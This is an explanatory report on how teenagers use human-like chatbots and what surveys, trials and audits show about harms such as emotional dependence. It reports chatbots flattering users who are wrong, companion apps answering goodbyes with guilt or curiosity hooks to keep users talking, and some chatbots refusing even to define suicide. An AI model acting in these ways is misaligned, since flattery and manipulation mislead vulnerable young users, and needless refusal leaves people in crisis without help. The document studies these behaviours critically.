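# Human-like chatbots and minors: the harms, and how Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI and Snap test, monitor and restrict their products

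## What human-like chatbots are and how young people use them

A human-like chatbot is a program that holds open-ended conversations as a person would, whatever purpose its maker markets it for. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Meta and Snap have built others into their social apps, and Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. About two thirds of American teenagers use at least one of these products, mostly to look things up and get help with schoolwork. Fewer use them for company, role-play or advice about their feelings.

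Those smaller uses cause most of the worry. Several families have sued the maker of Character.AI, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it, as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In September 2025 the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain what they do about the risks to minors. (A minor is anyone under 18. A teen, in what follows, is a minor aged 13 to 17, the group that most providers admit.)

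### How a chatbot produces a reply

At the core of a chatbot is a language model, a very large mathematical function. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again on the slightly longer text. A reply of 200 words takes a few hundred such steps. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply, then

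P(reply | text so far) = P(t₁ | text so far) × P(t₂ | text so far, t₁) × …

Chatbots generate their replies partly at random, so the same question can get a sensible answer once and a bad one the next time. Testing how a chatbot handles a question therefore requires asking it more than once.

Developers first train the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a recipe or an argument equally well, but has no particular tendency to be helpful or friendly. Developers then train it to imitate good answers written by people. Next, people or another model compare pairs of replies and mark the better one, and developers adjust the model to produce replies more like those preferred. Much of a chatbot's patience and warmth comes from this stage. So does some of its sycophancy, the tendency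 to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong or at risk, because raters often prefer replies that agree with them.

The provider can also steer a finished model without any more training, simply by putting text in front of the conversation. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider gives the model before the user's first message, and users normally don't see it. A persona is more text of the same sort: a name, a history, a way of speaking. The same model can produce an algebra tutor after one such text and a jealous boyfriend after another. Even a product for a separate age group may need no separate model. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI switches on for accounts it knows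 or suspects to belong to teens. (A safety classifier is a second model that reads messages and flags those that suggest a given risk.)

Memory works the same way. The model itself keeps nothing from one message to the next, so the provider's software sends it the conversation so far with each new message. For memory across conversations, the software saves notes or old transcripts and adds the relevant parts to what it sends. To the user, the chatbot seems to remember them. It might ask on Thursday how Tuesday's exam went. Strictly speaking, a teenager with months of history and a tester with a new account are not talking to the same thing, because the model is continuing different texts.

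### Companion chatbots and general assistants

A companion chatbot is one that its maker designs or markets as a friend, partner, confidant or character. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these products with older chatbots, which followed scripts and gave out information. A general assistant is a chatbot that its maker sells for many tasks. The distinction between companions and assistants helps describe what companies offer, but it is a poor guide to how a given teenager uses a chatbot from any of the four main providers.

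Character Technologies runs Character.AI, where users write characters and publish them for others to talk to. A character might be a vampire from a television series or an older sister who always has time. The site is a clear example of a companion product, but the company calls itself an "entertainment platform" in court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It was still running the site when it announced its bankruptcy in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Some of the use fits the entertainment label. Yu and colleagues studied 253 chat logs from 11 users aged 13 to 21, which included joint story-writing as well as romance and requests for comfort. In mid-2025 the company marketed the product to children as young as 13, as Robb and Mann noted in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). That November, it ended open-ended chat for minors. *Teens,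 Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, a Pew Research Center survey by Faverio and Sidoti (2025), found that 9% of American teens used Character.AI shortly before the change.

OpenAI's ChatGPT is the standard general assistant. Its minimum age is 13, it had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, and 59% of teens in the Pew survey used it. Teens can use the same app for tutoring and for the kind of reassurance a friend might give. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old in Texas said he has chatbots write practice test questions for him. He also described being so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?"

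Meta AI is a general assistant inside Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp. Meta has also offered AI characters with names and personalities in these apps, including some made by users. Instagram's minimum age is 13. In the Pew survey, 63% of teens used Instagram and 20% used Meta AI, but Pew did not ask about the characters separately.

Snap's My AI functions as an assistant that answers general questions, but it appears in Snapchat's chat list among the user's actual friends, and users can give it a name and an avatar. Snapchat accepts users aged 13 and older. Pew found that 55% of teens use the app and 46% open it daily, but it did not ask about My AI, so those figures measure only how many teens have access to the chatbot.

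Teens seem to seek company from general-purpose chatbots as well as companion products. In the same Pew survey, 16% of teens had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, but only 9% used Character.AI at all (McClain, Anderson et al., *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026). Even if all the Character.AI users chatted casually there, many of the teens who had casual conversations must have had them elsewhere. Some may have used smaller companion apps that Pew didn't list, such as Replika, but most seem more likely to have used ChatGPT, which had more than six times as many teen users as Character.AI.

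### How many minors use them

Pew surveyed 1,458 teens online between September 25 and October 9, 2025, and asked whether they ever use "an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai". Sixty-four percent said they did, and 28% said they did so daily, including 4% who chose "almost constantly". The margin of error for the whole sample is 3.3 percentage points. Pew recruited the teens through parents on a panel built by random sampling of addresses, but 449 of the 2,067 eligible parents would not let the researchers contact their child, and nobody knows whether those children use chatbots more or less than the rest. Parents are not a good substitute source, since McClain and colleagues found that only about half of them said their teen uses chatbots.

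Teens mostly use chatbots for ordinary things. McClain and colleagues found that 57% had used one to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork and 47% for fun.

In April and May 2025, a few months before Pew's survey, Robb and Mann surveyed 1,060 teens about "AI companions" for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families and campaigns for stricter rules on technology. They found, in a widely reported result, that 72% of teens had used one at least once, 52% did so a few times a month or more, and 13% did so daily. Taken at face value, the 72% conflicts with Pew's lower figure for teens who use chatbots, since every AI companion is a chatbot.

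The definition Robb and Mann gave respondents before asking the question probably explains much of the difference. They described companions as "like digital friends or characters" and named Character.AI and Replika, but added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could also count. They excluded tools that only answer questions. A teenager who had once asked ChatGPT about a bad day could reasonably say yes, and some who had only asked it about homework may have said yes too. Answers to a later question also suggest this. Of all respondents, 46% said they saw or used AI companions as "a tool or program", while 33% reported some social use, which included conversation practice (18%), emotional support (12%), role-play (12%), friendship (9%) and romance or flirting (8%). The surveys also used different verbs. Pew's "ever use" suggests a habit, while the 72% includes teenagers who had tried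 a companion only once.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) is a later, broader survey. Between March 18 and 26, 2026, SSRS asked 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 which kinds of AI they had ever used. Sixty-seven percent had used chatbots "such as ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Claude, or Copilot". The share rose with age, from 58% of those aged 9 to 12 to 77% of those aged 16 and 17. The examples don't include any companion products, Meta AI or Snapchat's My AI, so a child who had used only My AI might have answered no.

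In the same survey, 40% of children named ChatGPT when asked an open question about which AI they use *most often*. This much-repeated figure leaves out children who use ChatGPT but use another AI more, so it does not conflict with Pew's 59%, which counts every teen who uses ChatGPT at all. Only 2% named an AI from a social media company, a group that included Meta, Grok and Snapchat. This is weak evidence that few children use Meta's and Snap's chatbots, since a teenager can talk to Snapchat's My AI every week and still use ChatGPT more.

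Two more surveys came out within days of each other in October 2026. One was another Common Sense Media survey, of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17, about their free time. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 65% of them had used a chatbot or companion, including 77% of teens and 36% of nine-year-olds, who are four years below the usual minimum age. The JED Foundation, a mental-health charity, surveyed 5,500 students of the same ages in schools, and NPR reported that 90% of them had used a chatbot.

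| Survey | Respondents | Date | Asked about | Had used it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robb and Mann | 1,060, aged 13–17 | April–May 2025 | AI companions, with ChatGPT counting if used as one | 72% |
| Faverio and Sidoti | 1,458, aged 13–17 | September–October 2025 | AI chatbots ("ever use") | 64% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204, aged 9–17 | March 2026 | AI chatbots, from a list of general assistants | 67% |
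| Youth AI Safety Institute | 1,211, aged 9–17 | Published October 2026 | Chatbots or companions, in free time | 65% |
| JED Foundation, in NPR | 5,500 students, aged 9–17 | Published October 2026 | AI chatbots | 90% |

The figures in the last column can't be read as a trend or subtracted from one another, because the surveys differ in the ages they cover, whether they count homework, and whether researchers reached children through parents or schools. Even the two 2026 surveys by Common Sense Media, whose totals nearly agree, differ for the youngest children. The first found that 58% of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot, while the second, which left out use at school, found that just under half had.

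Surveys may agree more when they ask about a specific purpose than when they ask about a type of product. Pew and Robb and Mann report different figures for how many teens use which products, but each found that 12% of teens had turned to the technology for emotional support. Results still depend heavily on wording. In the March 2026 survey, 37% of the children who used AI had at some point used it to discuss "feelings or personal problems", though only 13% did so at least weekly. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that 19% of people aged 12 to 21 had sought advice from a chatbot for times when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. These surveys can only place the share of teens who use chatbots this way roughly between one in ten and one in three.

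### Testing, monitoring and mitigation

The FTC asked the seven companies how they "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment", and separately how they mitigate those impacts. Companies tend not to distinguish between these activities when they describe their safety work, although each activity is evidence of something different.

Testing means sending a chatbot messages chosen in advance and scoring the replies. The company can do this before release, and outsiders can do it afterwards, often with a simulated teen, which is a tester, a script or a second model posing as a teenager. A test can establish that a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to a certain message, but not how many real teenagers send that message.

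Monitoring means checking real users' conversations, usually with safety classifiers because there are too many for people to read. It could in principle supply the missing number, but only the provider holds the conversations, so outsiders mostly have to rely on what it chooses to publish. The count will also omit any kind of distress that the classifier misses.

Mitigation is any change that a provider makes to reduce harm, such as having the chatbot refuse romantic role-play, adding a crisis referral (a reply that directs a user at risk to a hotline, a professional or a trusted adult), or closing a feature to minors. To show that a mitigation works, somebody has to test the chatbot before and after the change, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did when it ran the same prompts on ChatGPT before and after the August 2026 launch of the teen version. Even then, a difference may have another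 cause if the company changed the underlying model between the tests. Some mitigations also depend on monitoring. A parental alert, which is a notice to a linked parent that a teen's conversation looks dangerous, goes out only if a classifier flags the conversation.

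## Design features that make a chatbot seem like a friend

Several design choices make a chatbot seem like a person, and a provider can mostly make each one separately. For example, it can give a tutor a name but no memory, or build an assistant that flatters its users but has no name. If researchers knew which features did harm, a provider could drop those from teen accounts and keep the rest. But most experiments so far have varied several features together, and nearly all have studied adults.

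### The features one by one

The simplest feature is a named persona, often with a picture or a voice. This gives users somebody to address, and they tend to apply the manners and expectations they have with other people to the chatbot.

Developers can also train the model itself to sound warm. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound more caring without changing their content, then trained five models on the rewritten conversations. Two passes through this small collection produced most of the change.

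Some chatbots go further and claim to have feelings or a body. A chatbot may write that it missed the user, or that it took a selfie this morning. Language models readily produce such sentences in character because they learned from text that people wrote about themselves. The provider mainly has to decide whether to suppress them, as some providers' rules for minors now require. These claims are likely to make users feel cared for, and sometimes responsible for the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the companion app Replika in which dependent users often believed that the chatbot had needs they must attend to. The editorial *When Compliance Is Not Safety* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and colleagues, 2026) argues from earlier scholarship that reminding users they are talking to a program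 does not reliably remove a chatbot's emotional influence on somebody in distress.

A chatbot's memory of past conversations seems to have less effect than one might expect from a feature that links separate chats into something like a continuing relationship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied 2,028 British adults over four weeks and gave only some of them a chatbot with access to their earlier conversations. Those participants noticed the difference, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 against 33 in the other group. They saw the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, but they didn't enjoy it more or feel better. Memory may matter more after a year than after a month.

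A chatbot can talk to any number of people at any hour unless its provider adds a restriction, such as a time limit. Human friends are sometimes asleep or busy, so the chatbot may become the easiest to turn to at two in the morning. Most of what researchers know about constant availability comes from cases where it was interrupted. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research on Replika users who experienced the chatbot as always present and reported intense feelings of loss when the company changed it.

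Training on people's preferences encourages sycophancy, which can mean agreeing with a user's factual claim or affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call the second kind social sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They measured it as the share of replies endorsing what the user did, out of all replies that took a clear position. Across 11 models, the models' rate was 49% higher than humans'. When given posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

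In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 American adults discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who used a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who used a non-sycophantic one, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied flattery and human-like tone independently. Tone made no significant difference to people's judgments, so making a sycophantic chatbot sound more mechanical would probably not reduce its effect on them.

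Warmth and sycophancy are therefore separable in principle, but training a model to be warmer seems to make it more sycophantic too. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warmer models had error rates on factual and medical questions 7 percentage points higher on average than the originals. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to nearly 12 when the user expressed sadness. Two models they trained in a colder style showed no such increase in errors. They tested models rather than people, and their questions had checkable answers, unlike most of what an upset teenager asks. Still, a provider that makes its chatbot gentler for unhappy users may also make it worse at correcting them.

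Follow-up questions are harder to judge, because good listeners and good tutors ask them too. A developer can get a chatbot to end its replies with a question by rewarding that habit in training or adding a line to the system prompt. The question gives the user something to answer, so it tends to lengthen the conversation. The main issue is probably whether the question serves the user's purpose or simply keeps the conversation open. Outside testers have found engagement cues (wording or features that invite the user to keep talking) even in ChatGPT for Teens.

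A chatbot needs software outside the model to message a user first. The software finds users who have stopped chatting, gives the model their earlier conversation with an instruction to write an opening message, and sends the result as a notification. The other features leave the user to decide when to talk, but this one is meant to bring back people who had stopped. On a phone, the notification looks just like a text from a friend.

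### What counts as emotional dependence

Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that crowds out people or is hard to stop. Neither frequent use nor enjoyment is enough to qualify, since a teenager can chat every day and still stop easily during a holiday. Drawing on research on motivation, Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking an experience from wanting it. The two usually go together, but people with addictions can want something more and more while liking it less.

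A chatbot can help people feel better and still be hard for them to give up. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes a study that sorted users of companion chatbots into types. One type, "satisfied dependents", were less lonely than others but also scored higher on problematic use.

Fang and colleagues measure emotional dependence by asking people how distressed they feel when separated from the chatbot and how much they need it. They measure problematic use separately, as compulsive use that damages other parts of life. A single conversation is poor evidence of either, since it can't show that a chatbot is crowding out friends. When Yu and colleagues showed real Character.AI chats to parents and specialists in developmental psychology, parents tended to rate the risk as high as soon as a worrying topic came up, while the specialists wanted to know how often it happened and for how long. The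 definition used here is closer to the specialists' approach.

An isolated girl of 15 might talk to the same character every night and also begin to see her friends more. The chatbot comforts her and isn't replacing anyone, so whether she is dependent on it depends on whether she could stop. If the site went down for a week and she was merely annoyed, she would not be dependent. She would be if she lay awake during the outage, or if she kept leaving her friends early to get back to the character, even though her social life had improved. Her improved social life also doesn't show that the chatbot helped, because it might have improved anyway.

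A boy who asks a homework assistant about every decision, from which subject to drop to how to answer a text, relies on it for judgment. He may find it very hard to stop, and the habit may well be bad for him, but it is not emotional dependence unless he also gets some comfort or company from the chatbot. In practice, the two are hard to separate. The Texas student who kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK was asking about a chemistry test and also looking for reassurance.

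Questionnaires may not separate the two cases either. In a trial by Fang and colleagues, dependence rose more steeply with heavy use among people assigned to impersonal topics than among those who could talk about anything. The researchers suggest this could be a "cognitive dependence" on the chatbot for decisions, but they can't explain the result from their data. A scale about separation and need would give a high score to a boy who panics without his chatbot, even if he used it only for homework.

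### What happened to adults over several weeks

That trial, run by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, is one of the largest on the subject. They asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups.

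A more human-like chatbot does not always lead to more dependence. At equal time spent, users of the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower for emotional dependence than text users on a five-point scale, and users of the neutral voice scored 0.07 lower. These differences are small, and the advantages of voice faded with longer daily use. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of human-likeness, because the text version used the most supportive language, with empathetic responses in 47% of its messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one.

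Participants ended the month slightly less lonely on average, and socialising slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused either change, and the time of year might explain both. People who used the chatbot for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent than the rest, even after adjusting for their starting scores. But nobody was assigned to use it for longer, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more.

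Kirk and colleagues varied warmth more directly, using a technique called a steering vector. At each step a language model represents the text so far as a long list of internal numbers, h. The researchers trained a second list, v, that pushes the model towards what they call relationship-seeking, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. Software then adds a multiple of v while the model runs:

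h′ = h + λv

The model is unchanged when λ is 0, very warm at 1, and cold and formal at −1. Each participant talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. At the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with a warm version scored 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended, and about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future.

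About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, judging by their sadness at the end of conversations and their ratings of the chatbot. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, roughly one more person showed this pattern. This pattern is at most an early sign of dependence, since the measure doesn't cover whether people could stop using the chatbot or had neglected anybody. Over the month, warmth made no detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health.

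The effects on attachment peaked at around λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. On the same scale, the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28 without any steering, and relationship-seeking scores had been rising since 2023. Ordinary commercial models may therefore be approaching the level at which people become most attached.

Results from a dedicated companion app look similar. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial of this design with 183 people. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Participants who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported a greater effect on their dealings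 with people.

Kirk's and Fang's participants were all adults, so their trials can't be used to estimate the size of any effect in teenagers. The trials do make it likely that warmth can produce some attachment in teens, because the process doesn't seem to depend on being an adult. The lack of measurable harm in the trials is weaker evidence about teens, because adults who talk to a chatbot for ten minutes a day in a supervised study are in a very different position from a 14-year-old who talks to one for hours at night.

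### Goodbyes, return visits and revenue

The way chatbots respond when a user tries to leave provides some evidence on commercial motive. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps by having a language model play the user and say goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers classified each app's replies to 200 of these goodbyes. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, for instance suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, that the chatbot would suffer, or that it had something more to say. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

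They then tested the tactics in an experiment with 1,161 adults, whose average age was 42. Participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. All five tactics made people stay longer. After the neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. Among a sample of those who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

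In a further experiment, the curiosity message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't seem to require an established relationship. The message adds a minute or two to the conversation, which is far from dependence, and the participants were again adults. Teenagers would probably be curious too, but these experiments don't show how much longer they would stay.

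The audit also can't show that the companies intended any of this. On Character.AI, for example, the researchers used popular characters, and a character written as clingy will say clingy things at a goodbye. But the companies have a reason to leave such behaviour in place. Companion apps earn money mostly from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, and De Freitas and colleagues point out that all of these benefit when users stay longer. The risk of driving users away depends on the tactic. In their last experiment, a chatbot that described grabbing the user's arm raised people's stated intention to quit the app from 46 to 74 on a 100-point scale. The curiosity message, which had kept people longest, didn't raise it at all.

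Companies can also end up with such features without planning to. Training on users' ratings rewards flattery, and Kirk's results suggest that it rewards warmth too, because developers usually collect the ratings after a single conversation, when warmth is most appealing.

The clearest evidence of a deliberate aim to bring users back concerns Meta. In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked documents about training chatbots made with Meta's AI Studio to message users first. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) quotes the stated aim, which was to "improve re-engagement and user retention". The group campaigns for a legal duty of care on chatbot companies, but the quoted words leave little doubt about the purpose. Meta confirmed that it was testing such messages. It said a chatbot would send one only within 14 days of a conversation the user had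 started, and only if the user had sent at least five messages. The chatbot would stop if the user didn't answer. Those limits would prevent repeated pestering, but they would also direct the messages at people who had already shown some interest. The documents show what Meta wanted from the feature, but not whether it made any teenager dependent.

### Why adolescents might be more susceptible

People who worry about teenagers often argue that adolescents are especially sensitive to acceptance, more likely to treat a chatbot as a person, and more likely to come to rely on it, at an age when that reliance does more harm. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), which showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 two short transcripts of a chatbot responding to a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. One chatbot was warm and promised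 always to be there, while the other was also supportive but said that AI has no feelings and kept to an informational tone.

Of those who expressed a view, 67% preferred the warm chatbot, 14% preferred the other and the rest liked both equally. Participants rated the warm one as more human-like (4.0 against 3.3 on a five-point scale) and emotionally closer (3.6 against 2.8). Kim and colleagues conclude that the two seemed similarly helpful, but the data support this only weakly. The warm chatbot scored 0.41 points higher on helpfulness, a larger gap than the 0.31 points on trust, although only the trust gap was statistically significant. Participants read somebody else's conversation and never talked to either chatbot, so the experiment measures first impressions.

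The teens' preference for the warm style fits the idea that adolescents respond to signs of acceptance. Kim and colleagues also cite developmental research showing that young people are highly sensitive to how their peers judge them. But a chatbot's approval may matter less than a peer's because it is so easy to get. The experiment also can't show that teens respond more strongly to warmth than adults do, because the parents, who chose the warm style less often (53%), were choosing for their child.

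Evidence that adolescents more readily take a chatbot for a person than adults do is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which younger teens, especially those under 15, sometimes described chatbots as friends much like their human friends. In their own data, age was unrelated to how human the chatbots seemed, but the participants were aged 11 to 15, which is too narrow a range to settle the matter. In Kirk's trial, four weeks with a warm chatbot also raised adults' impression that AI seems conscious by 11 points out of 100.

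There is better evidence that some teens are more drawn to warm chatbots than others. Teens who preferred the warm chatbot had worse family relationships than those who preferred the informational one (47 against 52 on a scale where the average is 50) and more anxiety (51 against 45). This is worrying because the teens who like warmth most may have the fewest people to turn to. But preferring a warm chatbot doesn't mean depending on it, and we can't tell from the study whether unhappy teens seek out warm chatbots or whether using them contributed to the unhappiness. It's also unclear whether being young adds to the risk. Among the adults in Fang's trial, older participants were slightly more likely to become dependent.

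The claim that dependence does more harm in adolescence is based mainly on expert judgment. The specialists interviewed by Yu and colleagues worried that text chatbots lack the facial expressions and tone of voice from which teens learn social skills. That seems plausible, but there were only 13 specialists, and they were responding to chat excerpts rather than following any teenager over time. Specialists and parents also thought teens might benefit from using age-appropriate characters to rehearse difficult conversations before having them with real people.

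## What studies show about effects on young people

Most research on chatbots and minors consists of surveys that question each person once. They show that many teenagers ask chatbots for advice when they feel bad, and that those who depend on chatbots tend to be more anxious than other teenagers. They can't show whether the chatbot helped, harmed or had no effect on them. A few studies have followed minors over time or recorded what they type. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned minors to use an ordinary chatbot such as ChatGPT for several weeks and then checked how they were doing, as researchers have done with adults.

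### Possible harms and claimed benefits

Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* and found that some chatbots failed to notice a user was at risk of suicide, and others noticed but gave wrong details for a crisis service. Some refused to discuss suicide at all, even when asked "What is suicide?" A refusal can feel like a dismissal to someone who has worked up the courage to ask, even if it looks cautious.

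Sexual content is a separate worry. It covers chatbots that join in erotic role-play with a minor or produce explicit text or pictures on request. Plain answers about contraception probably shouldn't count, since a 15-year-old may need them and not want to ask a parent.

Emotional dependence and isolation go together, because one sign of dependence is that the chatbot replaces contact with other people. Ha and colleagues at Arizona State University call this "relational displacement", EducationHQ reported. They worry that a teenager who takes every quarrel to a chatbot avoids difficult talks with friends and family, and so never develops the skills that help protect against depression and loneliness.

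Bad health advice can be an error, such as a wrong dose, or it can be accurate and soothing each time but harmful as a habit. An anxious boy who asks every evening whether his headache is a tumour may get a sensible answer each time, yet become less and less able to cope without reassurance.

Chatbots may also reinforce delusions. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) describe four roles a chatbot could play. It could set off new symptoms during intense use, strengthen early ones, help the user elaborate a false story, or become the subject of the delusion, as when somebody believes the chatbot is alive and persecuting them. The evidence is mostly case reports. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a review of 36 cases reported in the media, in which adolescents had a disproportionate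 share of the severe outcomes. But journalists are more likely to write about a child's breakdown than an adult's, so the review is weak evidence about who is most at risk.

The main claimed benefit of chatbots is that they can help young people who get no other help. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, point out that more than half of young Americans with mental-health needs get no support, because of cost, waiting lists, stigma and a shortage of clinicians. A chatbot is usually free and answers at once. Teenagers can also ask it for help without telling an adult, which many of them want but which worries adults.

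Some teenagers may find it easier to tell a chatbot something difficult before telling a person. *As AI becomes part of kids' response to online harm* (2026) presents a survey of more than 1,000 American children aged 9 to 17 by Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse. Children who had experienced a sexual interaction online were twice as likely to seek help from a chatbot as children who had experienced bullying online. This fits the idea that children take their most embarrassing problems to a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they go on to tell anyone else.

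The evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness comes from adults. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, describes a study in which some students felt less lonely after using a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Zuromski and colleagues report that 3% of the students in what appears to be the same study said an AI companion had kept them from attempting suicide. That would be a very large benefit if accurate, but it relies on the students' own accounts of what they would otherwise have done.

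### What each kind of study can establish

A cross-sectional survey questions each person once. With a good sample, it can establish how many teenagers do something and which teenagers do it more, but not what causes what. Covering new survey results in October 2026, NPR reported that how children use chatbots "is tied to their mental health". That would be true if some uses of chatbots made children unhappy, but also if unhappy children went looking for chatbots, which researchers call reverse causation.

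A survey can make a chatbot look harmful even when it isn't, if distressed students are more likely to use it. Suppose 200 of a school's 1,000 students are distressed. Half of them turn to a chatbot for comfort, and so do a tenth of the other 800. Of the chatbot's 180 users, 100 (56%) are distressed, compared with 100 (12%) of the 820 non-users. A survey would find distress more than four times as common among users, although the chatbot has harmed nobody. Even if the chatbot had helped 20 of the distressed users recover, 44% of users would still be distressed, compared with 12% of non-users.

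A third factor can also produce both the distress and the chatbot use. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a cross-sectional study of adolescents, found that those who reported more emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI. Anxiety accounted for only a small part of the link between abuse and dependence. A researcher who measured only anxiety and dependence would have found a link between them and might have missed the abuse at home.

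A longitudinal survey questions the same people at least twice, so it can establish which change came first. The usual method is a cross-lagged model. If D is a teenager's distress, C is their dependence on a chatbot, and the subscripts mark the first and second survey, researchers estimate

D₂ = a·D₁ + b·C₁ + error

C₂ = c·C₁ + d·D₁ + error

The terms a and c account for the fact that people who score high the first time usually score high again. If d is positive, distressed teenagers later became more dependent than their starting level would predict. If b is positive, dependent teenagers later became more distressed than their starting level would predict. This method improves on a single survey, but it doesn't rule out other causes, such as a divorce between the surveys, which could raise both scores. The model also can't detect effects that come and go faster than the gap between surveys.

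A randomised trial accounts for other causes by assigning chatbot use at random. It can establish an average effect, at least for the people, product and period it covers. But the worst harms are uncommon, so detecting a change in them takes a large trial. McBain and colleagues cite a 2023 government survey in which almost one in ten American high-school students reported a suicide attempt. If a chatbot raised the rate of attempts during a trial from 10% to 12%, the trial would need about 3,800 teenagers per group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. An ethics committee would probably not approve a trial that expected such a result.

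Real chat logs record what people typed, including things they may have forgotten or may not want to admit in a survey. Logs alone can't show how anyone felt the next day. Tests with simulated teenagers provide even less evidence about effects on young people, because they measure only the chatbot's behavior.

### The national survey on mental-health advice

The most careful estimate of how many young Americans ask chatbots for mental-health advice comes from a November 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues. They invited 1,727 people aged 12 to 21 from a panel that the research institute RAND recruits from random samples of postal addresses. Of those invited, 1,009 answered, including 687 minors. The researchers weighted the answers to match the national population by age, sex, race and region.

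Respondents answered whether they had ever used a chatbot, with ChatGPT, Gemini, My AI, Character.AI and Meta AI listed as examples. Those who had used one also answered whether they had ever sought its advice when feeling "sad, angry, nervous, or stressed". A 12-year-old can easily understand this wording, but it also covers ordinary, passing feelings, so a girl who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before a piano exam would count.

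Of all respondents, 19.2% said yes. People often quote this as the figure for adolescents, as Nagata and colleagues do, but 40% of the weighted sample was aged 18 to 21, and that group had the highest rate, 24.1%. The rate x among those aged 12 to 17 follows from

0.404 × 24.1 + 0.596 × x = 19.2

which gives about 16%. So it is closer to one in six minors than one in five. Even that average hides a steep rise with age. Without weighting, 10% of those aged 12 to 14 had asked for such advice, against 19% of those aged 15 to 17.

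Most respondents who had sought advice did so rarely. About 43% of them did so at least monthly, and 17% (roughly 3% of all respondents) did so at least weekly. The practice seems to be spreading. A similar survey by the same team in 2024 found that 13.1% had sought advice, though the wording was slightly different.

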